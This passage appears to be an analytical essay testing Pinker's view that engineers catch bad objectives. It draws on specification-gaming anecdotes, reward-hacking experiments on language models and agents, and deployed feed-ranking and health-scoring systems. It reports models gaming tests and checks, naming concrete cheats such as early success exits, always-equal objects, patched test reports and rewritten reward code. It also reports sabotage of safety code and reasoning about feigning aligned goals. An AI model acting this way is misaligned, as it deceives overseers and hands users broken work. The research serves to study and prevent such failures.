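A newer collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent systems. It gathers 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of over 100 researchers. Krakovna, Lehman and Clune are among the co-authors. The collection mostly leaves out tests that researchers stage to see whether a system will misbehave, so its surprises generally arose in work on something else. It also includes welcome surprises, such as a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, so not all 26 cases are failures.

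### Did testing work?

Judged by the five questions set out earlier, these cases seem to support Pinker's claim fairly well. The researchers who built the systems nearly always caught the errors themselves. The harm was slight, mostly lost time and, for Punch, a lost collaboration. The accounts seldom include repair times. Some repairs held, as with the white lines and Ofria's last fix, but Krcah's second score and the corrected carbon model each led to a new exploit.

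Hardly any of the systems in these early cases were meant for the public, so the cases neither support nor refute the strong reading of Pinker's view, that gross goal errors never reach the public. One exception on Krakovna's list is the commercial video game *Elite Dangerous*, in which computer-controlled opponents attacked players with absurdly powerful weapons. But a networking fault apparently caused this, so it is a doubtful example of a bad objective.

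An optimist can reasonably say that testing caught these errors. Researchers tried out an objective, saw a ridiculous result and changed the objective or the simulation. GenProg, the repair program that produced the empty lists, also deleted the files holding the correct answers and produced programs that slept forever to stay within a limit on computing time. Lehman and colleagues report that it eventually produced properly repaired programs, after researchers closed these loopholes.

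Critics point out that experts got very simple goals wrong. Stacking a red block on a blue one takes a few words to describe, but Krakovna and colleagues explain that rewarding the height of the red block's bottom face is not enough. The reward would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that the block lines up with the blue one. It is easy to forget one of these conditions because a person asked to stack blocks would never think of violating it.

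Critics can also say that the researchers noticed the failures because they were easy to see. The scores were little help, since the boat scored higher than a human player and Krcah's pole-shaped creatures had the best results in the experiment. Someone had to watch the behaviour and know what a race or a jump should look like. In the grasping case even watching wasn't enough, because the people who gave the reward were already watching.

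Testing an objective with one program doesn't show that it is safe for a more capable program. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong training algorithm may exploit a slight mistake in the objective in an intricate way that a weaker algorithm wouldn't find. An engineer who tests a bridge can expect the next lorry to behave much like the last, but an objective that has worked for years may fail when somebody improves the program trained on it.

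The critics have a stronger case that people specify goals incorrectly than that they can't fix those errors. Pinker's claim doesn't require engineers to get an objective right the first time, and these researchers could usually try as many times as they wanted. The cases also don't bear on his claim that intelligent systems understand what people mean. The boat program, for example, received only points and no instruction to win the race, so it couldn't have misread one.

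### What a list of failures leaves out

People who collect these cases choose striking ones. Lehman and colleagues call their own selection a "greatest hits" collection, and they would not have included a program that learned to jump when its designer rewarded jumping. In the discussion under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, Krakovna reported a number of new submissions after a burst of attention, so the list's growth may reflect a growing readership. The collections also overlap. The copied spreadsheet cites Lehman and colleagues for 14 of its 62 entries, so adding the totals would count some failures twice.

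The more basic problem is that nobody counted the rewards that worked. Sixty failures would be an alarming 10 percent of 600 objectives but only 0.01 percent of 600,000, and the lists are compatible with either figure. They show that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system and takes forms that experts don't foresee, but not how often a competent team should expect it.

Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They base this judgement on long experience, and they suggested a survey to measure how often surprises occur. More recent work on language models provides some measurements. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often models exploited flaws in eight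 settings. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the behaviour was harder to produce through reinforcement learning than the researchers had expected, a kind of result that a collection of anecdotes would leave out.

Selective reporting can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Lehman and colleagues explain that scientific papers conventionally present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. A researcher who fixes a faulty scoring rule and then gets good results will usually publish only the results obtained after the fix.

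Lists of specification gaming include only failures that someone noticed, and one of the collected cases could easily have been missed. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were edible and which were poisonous. The networks scored very well, but the researchers became suspicious because the best ones had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second item. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order. A larger network that used the same trick would have earned the same score without the sparse connections that made the researchers suspicious.

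## Experiments on how language models learn to cheat

Controlled experiments can show how often training goes wrong under given conditions and what would have prevented it, which a list of failures can't. The researchers choose the flaw in the objective, know what a correct answer looks like, and can train the same model again with one thing changed. Most of the experiments below involve language models, which developers train first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning. Many use programming tasks, because a computer can check both whether a program passes the tests and whether it really works.

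### How quality falls while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can train a language model to raise its score from a reward model before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. The large model chose between answers in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90 percent of those choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its gold score.

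They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. To express how far either method had moved from the original behaviour, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If *d* is its square root, the gold score starts at zero and follows

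*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The number α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of about 0.8, and the best of 1,400 gives 1.25, the peak. The best of 60,000 gives only 1.16, although the small reward model scores it highest.

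The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models allowed higher peaks, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

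These curves support both sides. The reward model's score keeps rising after quality has peaked, as the proxy did in the email example. But quality declines smoothly and predictably, so a team that regularly asks people to judge a sample of answers can stop optimizing near the peak, much as Pinker would expect.

Collecting more human judgements also helps, though with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the limit set by the number of comparisons rises by only about 41 percent. Once the model has moved further from its starting point than the data can support, more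 optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### Faults that only stronger systems show

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found much more sudden declines. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game) and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases, more capable systems scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt as the network grew.

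In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then never had to slow down, so average speed rose, but average journey time also rose because some passengers were stuck.

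An engineer who tried this reward on a small network and watched the cars merge might have seen no reason to reject it. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards rose together would have given a warning here, because they tended to move in opposite directions. This was the only case checked in which they did. In the others, the two usually rose together, but some systems still exploited the faulty reward. Pan and colleagues also built automatic detectors that compared each new system's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

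Two of the five cases are debatable failures, but the traffic cases are much clearer. The larger insulin network reduced the patient's health risk, and the researchers scored it lower because the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and restrictions low. It did worse only on a true reward that included a political penalty for acting before the public saw much illness.

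Larger models didn't always do worse, either. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The larger one over-optimised no more than the smaller, and both peaked at almost the same distance. Greater capability may matter most when a loophole takes skill to find or use, as holding back the right cars did.

Some later evidence suggests that testers can get a warning before a model cheats often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with exploitable tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86 percent, while its pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent. Throughout training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether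 each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The answers showed that the model increasingly understood the loopholes before cheating became common, and they predicted how much cheating would follow. A developer who measured only the current rate of cheating would have missed this warning.

### From flattery to sabotage

Training on one kind of cheating can also produce other kinds. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. The first task rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, a form of sycophancy, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The last task, on which they did not train the model, gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote that code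 in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in 7 of those it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. The rate was very low even with that training, and the researchers had arranged the tasks to lead up to this behavior. Retraining the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

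Anthropic's next major study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), used much more realistic tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues began with a model that had learned only from general text. They gave it descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests, in further documents in one version of the experiment and in its instructions in another. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

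The model learned three cheats that earned the reward without solving the problem. It could end a program early with the signal that normally means success, so the tests never ran. It could return an object that counted as equal to whatever the test expected. It could also add a file that changed how the testing software reported results.

When the model's cheating rose sharply, its behaviour also worsened on six tests of other misconduct, which nobody had trained it to commit. In one test, researchers asked for help with code for a safety project, including a tool to detect cheating, and the model tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of trials. In other scenarios, it cooperated with malicious actors. When simply asked about its goals, it wrote in half of its responses reasoning about appearing to share its developers' aims while having others. Researchers call it emergent misalignment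 when training on a narrow fault leads to much broader bad behaviour.

Anthropic then tried to repair the model. The most obvious remedy, ordinary safety training on chat-style questions, mostly hid the problem. The model behaved well when researchers tested it in conversation but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. A company that tested only conversations would have concluded that the repair had worked. This is probably the study's most important result for Pinker's claim about testing, because the conversation tests were sensible and still missed the misbehavior.

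Three other remedies worked. When the researchers prevented the model from cheating, the wider misconduct didn't appear. More varied safety training that included agent tasks also helped. The third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

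A plausible explanation is that a model learns to act like a character who breaks rules when it cheats against its developers' wishes, but not when it cheats with permission. Inoculation still leaves the developers with a model that learned to cheat during training, and they rely on it to behave differently once they remove the permission.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the central result on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model learned to cheat on nearly every task, and its scores for blackmail, framing a colleague and other misconduct rose with the cheating. When the instructions called cheating "aligned behavior in this case", those scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, on different models, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

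They also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The documents seemed to work, because in its answers to direct questions the model approved of cheating and defended that view under challenge. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for wider misconduct across the training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. The model's answers about cheating were a poor guide to the effects of later training.

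### How much did the researchers put there?

In all these experiments, the researchers set out to produce the fault. Denison and colleagues rewarded lesser misconduct first, while MacDiarmid and colleagues, like Jose and Stastny, told their models about the cheats. Judged by the five questions set out earlier, the results support neither side on whether companies release faulty systems. They show that ordinary training methods can turn a flaw in a test into serious misconduct, but the rates of misconduct depend on how the researchers arranged the flaws.

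One contrary result suggests that telling the model about the cheats may matter a great deal. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of exploitable programming tasks without describing any cheats. Both models discovered them anyway. In one of the more inventive solutions, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs the computer's commands with a dummy that always reported success. Its written reasoning often included the words "let's cheat".

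Yet the same six tests of wider misconduct that Anthropic had used showed almost no change. The researchers then tried to provoke wider misconduct by adding instructions that condemned cheating in extreme terms while continuing to reward it. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, but wider misconduct still didn't appear. Both models did become broadly misaligned when trained directly on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that documents about cheating may lead the model to associate cheating with a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too narrowly focused on software.

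They report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find the cheats unaided, which is the most encouraging detail for optimists. But other models find cheats more readily. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the file that checked the answer. With reinforcement learning alone, two of the eight learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

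The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning on models that had resisted cheating, but first trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the check, so about 1.2 percent of the examples, fewer than 200, were cheats. After the reinforcement learning, one model cheated on 96 percent of puzzles, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, still almost never did.

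This is better evidence about real development than the experiments with invented documents, because companies often train new models on the output of older ones. It also shows that an ordinary precaution can work. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. They could do this because arithmetic has known right answers, as in the Pentium example, but most work that people want from AI does not.

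In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), teaching a model good principles before reward training offered much less protection. Reward training raised a small OpenAI model's cheating rate from 3 to 38 percent on one set of programming problems. Versions that had first learned a written code of conduct, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats.

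### Agents that copy one another

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that build on each other's work, and this can change how a model behaves without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, writing down its design and predictions before running it, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

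Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the wrong test, or report the fault. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

Vaid next placed agents in teams that shared a record of their members' submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents did after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

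Once an agent could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, the rate reached 94 percent, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. A single example was enough for several models:

| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in view | Cheating with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. This may reflect its training, but Vaid warns that the ranking of the models could depend on the set-up. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) had found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

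Catching the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. That is far below 94 percent, so rejection helped, but it is nearly five times the rate for agents working alone. An agent that sees a rejected cheat still sees code that passes the test.

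Warnings worked better if they came early. In one set of trials, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, 12 cheated after one honest agent's warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread from 11 percent of the other agents to 30 percent within three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over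 with only written notes, the rate was 39 percent.

The evidence is narrower than the large total makes it look. About 80 percent of the agents used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Still, the released models behaved this way without special training, and a developer who had tested gpt-5.6-luna one agent at a time would have seen a modest problem, even though a team of agents could have a very serious one.

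### Tests that the model hasn't seen

Pinker's claim requires tests that find the fault. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the usual tests miss it. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agents had a full description of what to build and a set of tests that checked each feature separately, which they could run as often as they liked. A second set, which the agents never saw, checked whether the features worked together as the description required.

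Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but often much lower on the hidden ones. For Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. Gaps were wider on longer tasks and for weaker models, and giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close them. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, produced 2,900 lines of code that mostly looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

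Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is too broad a definition. An agent that builds every feature properly but fails to connect them has made an ordinary mistake. Khalifa and colleagues point out that code with honest errors can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so they used a separate monitor to look for signs of cheating. Ordinary mistakes would also explain why the gap was larger for weaker models and longer tasks.

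Either way, though, the customer gets a broken program that passed the tests the developer could see. The hidden tests found the faults using only the original description. A careful engineering team could write similar tests, so this result supports Pinker's view that testing can work. It also shows how important it is to keep those tests hidden from the system, because an agent that can see them can fit its work to them.

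Testers also need to test agents on hard enough tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, each with a deliberate loophole and five levels of difficulty. For most models and puzzles, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. A team that tests an agent only on easy tasks may therefore miss most of the cheating that its customers will see on hard ones.

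## Deployed ranking and scoring systems

Social media feeds and hospital software reached the public, so they test the strong reading of Pinker's view better than games and laboratory experiments do. Years before chatbots, companies used automatic scores to decide what billions of people read and which patients got extra care.

### How a feed chooses what to show

People on Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Software therefore chooses what each user sees by removing illegal material, selecting candidate posts, ranking them and inserting advertisements. The company wants people to keep using the service so that it can sell their attention to advertisers, but that aim doesn't determine which of two posts should come first. Engineers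 instead use engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments and other recorded actions.

For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to engage with it in each of several ways. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

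In 2018, Facebook used weights of 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2 percent chance of reacting with an emoji and a 1 percent chance of commenting. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. For an insulting post about politics, the chances are 4, 6 and 5 percent, so it scores 0.04 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.84 and appears above the photo. Most of that score comes from the possible comment, which earns 30 points whether it is grateful or angry.

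Facebook has said that its software can consider more than 10,000 signals (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*), so it isn't following a single crude goal. But the software combines all the signals into one score for each post, which is what Russell meant when he told Pinker that the number of goals was a red herring.

### What people respond to and what they want

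Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want the posts that such a ranking selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 Twitter users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

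The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the recent ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a moderate one.

| Measure | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
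| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, so engagement has some value as a proxy. But it failed on politics, where the ranking chose angrier tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service, so a team that tested it by time spent would have judged it a success and missed this failure.

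*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed but −0.15 for posts the ranking promoted. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, and a repeat of the study found a very slight match for Republicans. Reply weighting may explain the mismatch, because people often reply to a post when they object to it, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies hardly did. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because it relies on the recorded behaviour of only 149 people and no experiment has tested it.

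The obvious remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets they had collected this way, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is also a proxy, as developers found when they trained chatbots on users' approval.

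### What LeCun said about clicks

The exchange with LeCun that Russell recalled to Pinker took place in public Facebook comments in September 2019. LeCun had just published an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador arguing against fears of an AI takeover. His position was very close to Pinker's. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes.

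Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, citing social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun replied that people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier, and that it had also acted against clickbait and begun to favour posts shared by friends.

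Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had stopped optimizing for clicks after finding they were the wrong objective. It had given that objective to a system that wasn't especially clever but reached billions of people.

Russell gave a tidier account in his 2020 debate with Pinker for the Future of Life Institute. In that version, LeCun says that nobody would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally, then admits that clicks were "the incorrect objective". In the written exchange, LeCun's remark about stupidity concerned super-intelligent machines, and Russell, not LeCun, called the objective wrong. LeCun didn't dispute that, but he called the Facebook story unremarkable because people correct bad side effects when they emerge.

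Both men could fairly cite the example as support. A company full of experts had released a system with a poor objective, which is evidence against the strong reading, and had then replaced the objective, as the modest reading predicts. But LeCun's defence works only if the new objective was better. Facebook changed its ranking to favour friends' posts in January 2018, and by the time LeCun cited the change, the company's researchers had been warning colleagues for at least ten months that the new formula rewarded outrage.

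### Facebook's formula for meaningful interaction

The internal history is public because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of pages of company documents in 2021. In 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company, now called Meta, feared they might eventually leave. It decided to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

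According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff set the weights in a little over a month. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful. A spokeswoman said Facebook also ran three tests on some of its users before the launch. An RSVP to an event was worth 15 points, and a substantial comment, message or reshare was worth 30. The formula then reduced the total if the people involved weren't close, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers. In the example above, that would cut the insulting post's score to 0.55, just below the photo's.

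Facebook therefore ran tests and installed a kind of brake. But Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the survey didn't appear to ask about the content of posts or comments. Many people also told Facebook that they cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare could earn 30 points.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the change worked by the company's own measures. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories struggled. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and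 sites got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments.

Political parties noticed the effect too, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tactics, and BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from the company's own data and thought the heavy weight on reshares was largely responsible.

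Facebook made its corrections one at a time:

| Date | What staff found or proposed | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Negative comments went with more clicks | Cut an emoji reaction from five times the value of a like to four |
| 2019 | Angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, so staff proposed counting them less | Kept the same weight for every emoji |
| Spring 2020 | Removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares reduced false content | Removed it for civic and health posts |
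| September 2020 | Users disliked getting angry reactions to their posts | Cut the angry reaction to zero, after an earlier cut to 1.5 |
| July 2022 | Giving shares and comments less weight reduced political content | Applied this to political posts worldwide |

One safeguard had been failing unnoticed. When the software judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. Scores were normally a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that they had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high could still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

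The later corrections were also complicated. The Washington Times (2023), citing internal documents, reported that Meta at one point demoted all posts on sensitive topics much more harshly. Views of news publishers fell, users complained more about misinformation, and an internal analysis described the cost as "high and inefficient". Meta then chose the gentler change it announced in *Political Content in Feeds*. Meta had begun to rank sensitive posts more by what users said they valued, according to an account of other leaked documents quoted in Social Media Today.

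### Did the feeds change people's politics?

A bad objective need not do much damage, and the best-known experiments found less harm than many critics expected. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months around the 2020 US election, these users spent much less time on both services and saw less uncivil content on Facebook. But their political attitudes and polarisation, including how much they disliked the other party, didn't change significantly.

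Related experiments had similar results. Showing people fewer reshared posts, the content Facebook's staff had blamed most, didn't change their attitudes, according to Grossmann (2023) in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Showing them less from politically like-minded sources didn't either. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that altering YouTube's recommendations affected what people watched but barely changed their opinions.

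These results make it hard to blame feeds for most of America's political hostility, but they are weaker evidence on whether Facebook's objective was sound. A chronological feed has no better objective, and it showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, so Facebook's ranking was doing some good. The experiment also took place around the time Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, so it didn't test the 2018 weights. And it changed individuals' feeds while publishers and parties kept writing for the algorithm. If the formula had made a Polish party more negative, people with either kind of feed could have seen the result.

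*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of opinions about policy and current events. People who switched the other way didn't change, and neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party. The ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Switching off an algorithm may therefore reveal little about what it did when people first used it.

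A more targeted experiment did affect this dislike. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day trial in which software moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. This is a small effect for one person, but the trial was short and the platforms have many users.

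### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Such tools screen about 200 million Americans a year. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Its developers wanted to identify the patients who needed the most care. They trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost, because insurance claims record costs and sicker people usually cost more.

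The researchers checked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital against their medical records. The software didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore rated them as healthier than they were. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

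To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This ideal correction raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions.

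The software predicted costs well, so checking its predictions against actual costs would never have revealed the fault. To find it, someone had to compare the scores with illness, which was what the hospital cared about. The data for that comparison existed, unlike in the email example.

Obermeyer's team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Together they built a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. When they tested it on existing data, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same scores was 84 percent lower. The article described plans to add the improvement to the product but did not report a finished release.

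### Errors that a company can see

Judged by the five questions, both cases count against the strong reading, the health software more clearly. Its developers would surely have rejected a tool they knew would pass over sicker Black patients, yet it reached hospitals, and outsiders found the error. The harm to people who missed out on care could have been serious, but the study didn't measure what happened to them. The manufacturer cooperated once it knew about the error, as expected under the modest reading.

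Facebook's own staff found the fault, which gives Pinker's claim some support, but the company was slow to correct it. Angry reactions had extra weight for about three years, and the change for political posts came four and a half years after the launch. The angry reaction still had zero weight in October 2021, so that fix had lasted at least a year. The harm included more misinformation in people's feeds, but the effect on their politics is uncertain.

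The delay wasn't mainly an engineering failure. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed wider removal of the boost for long chains of reshares. She told colleagues how Zuckerberg had responded: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the metric the change was meant to correct, and Zuckerberg was using it to decide whether to launch the change.

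Pinker offers the safety culture of engineering as protection for the public, but engineers can follow that culture faithfully and still have a manager overrule them. This weakness in his argument remains even if, as one could object, the formula had no error from the company's point of view. If Facebook wanted engagement, the software did what its owners wanted, and the conflict was between the owners and everyone else.

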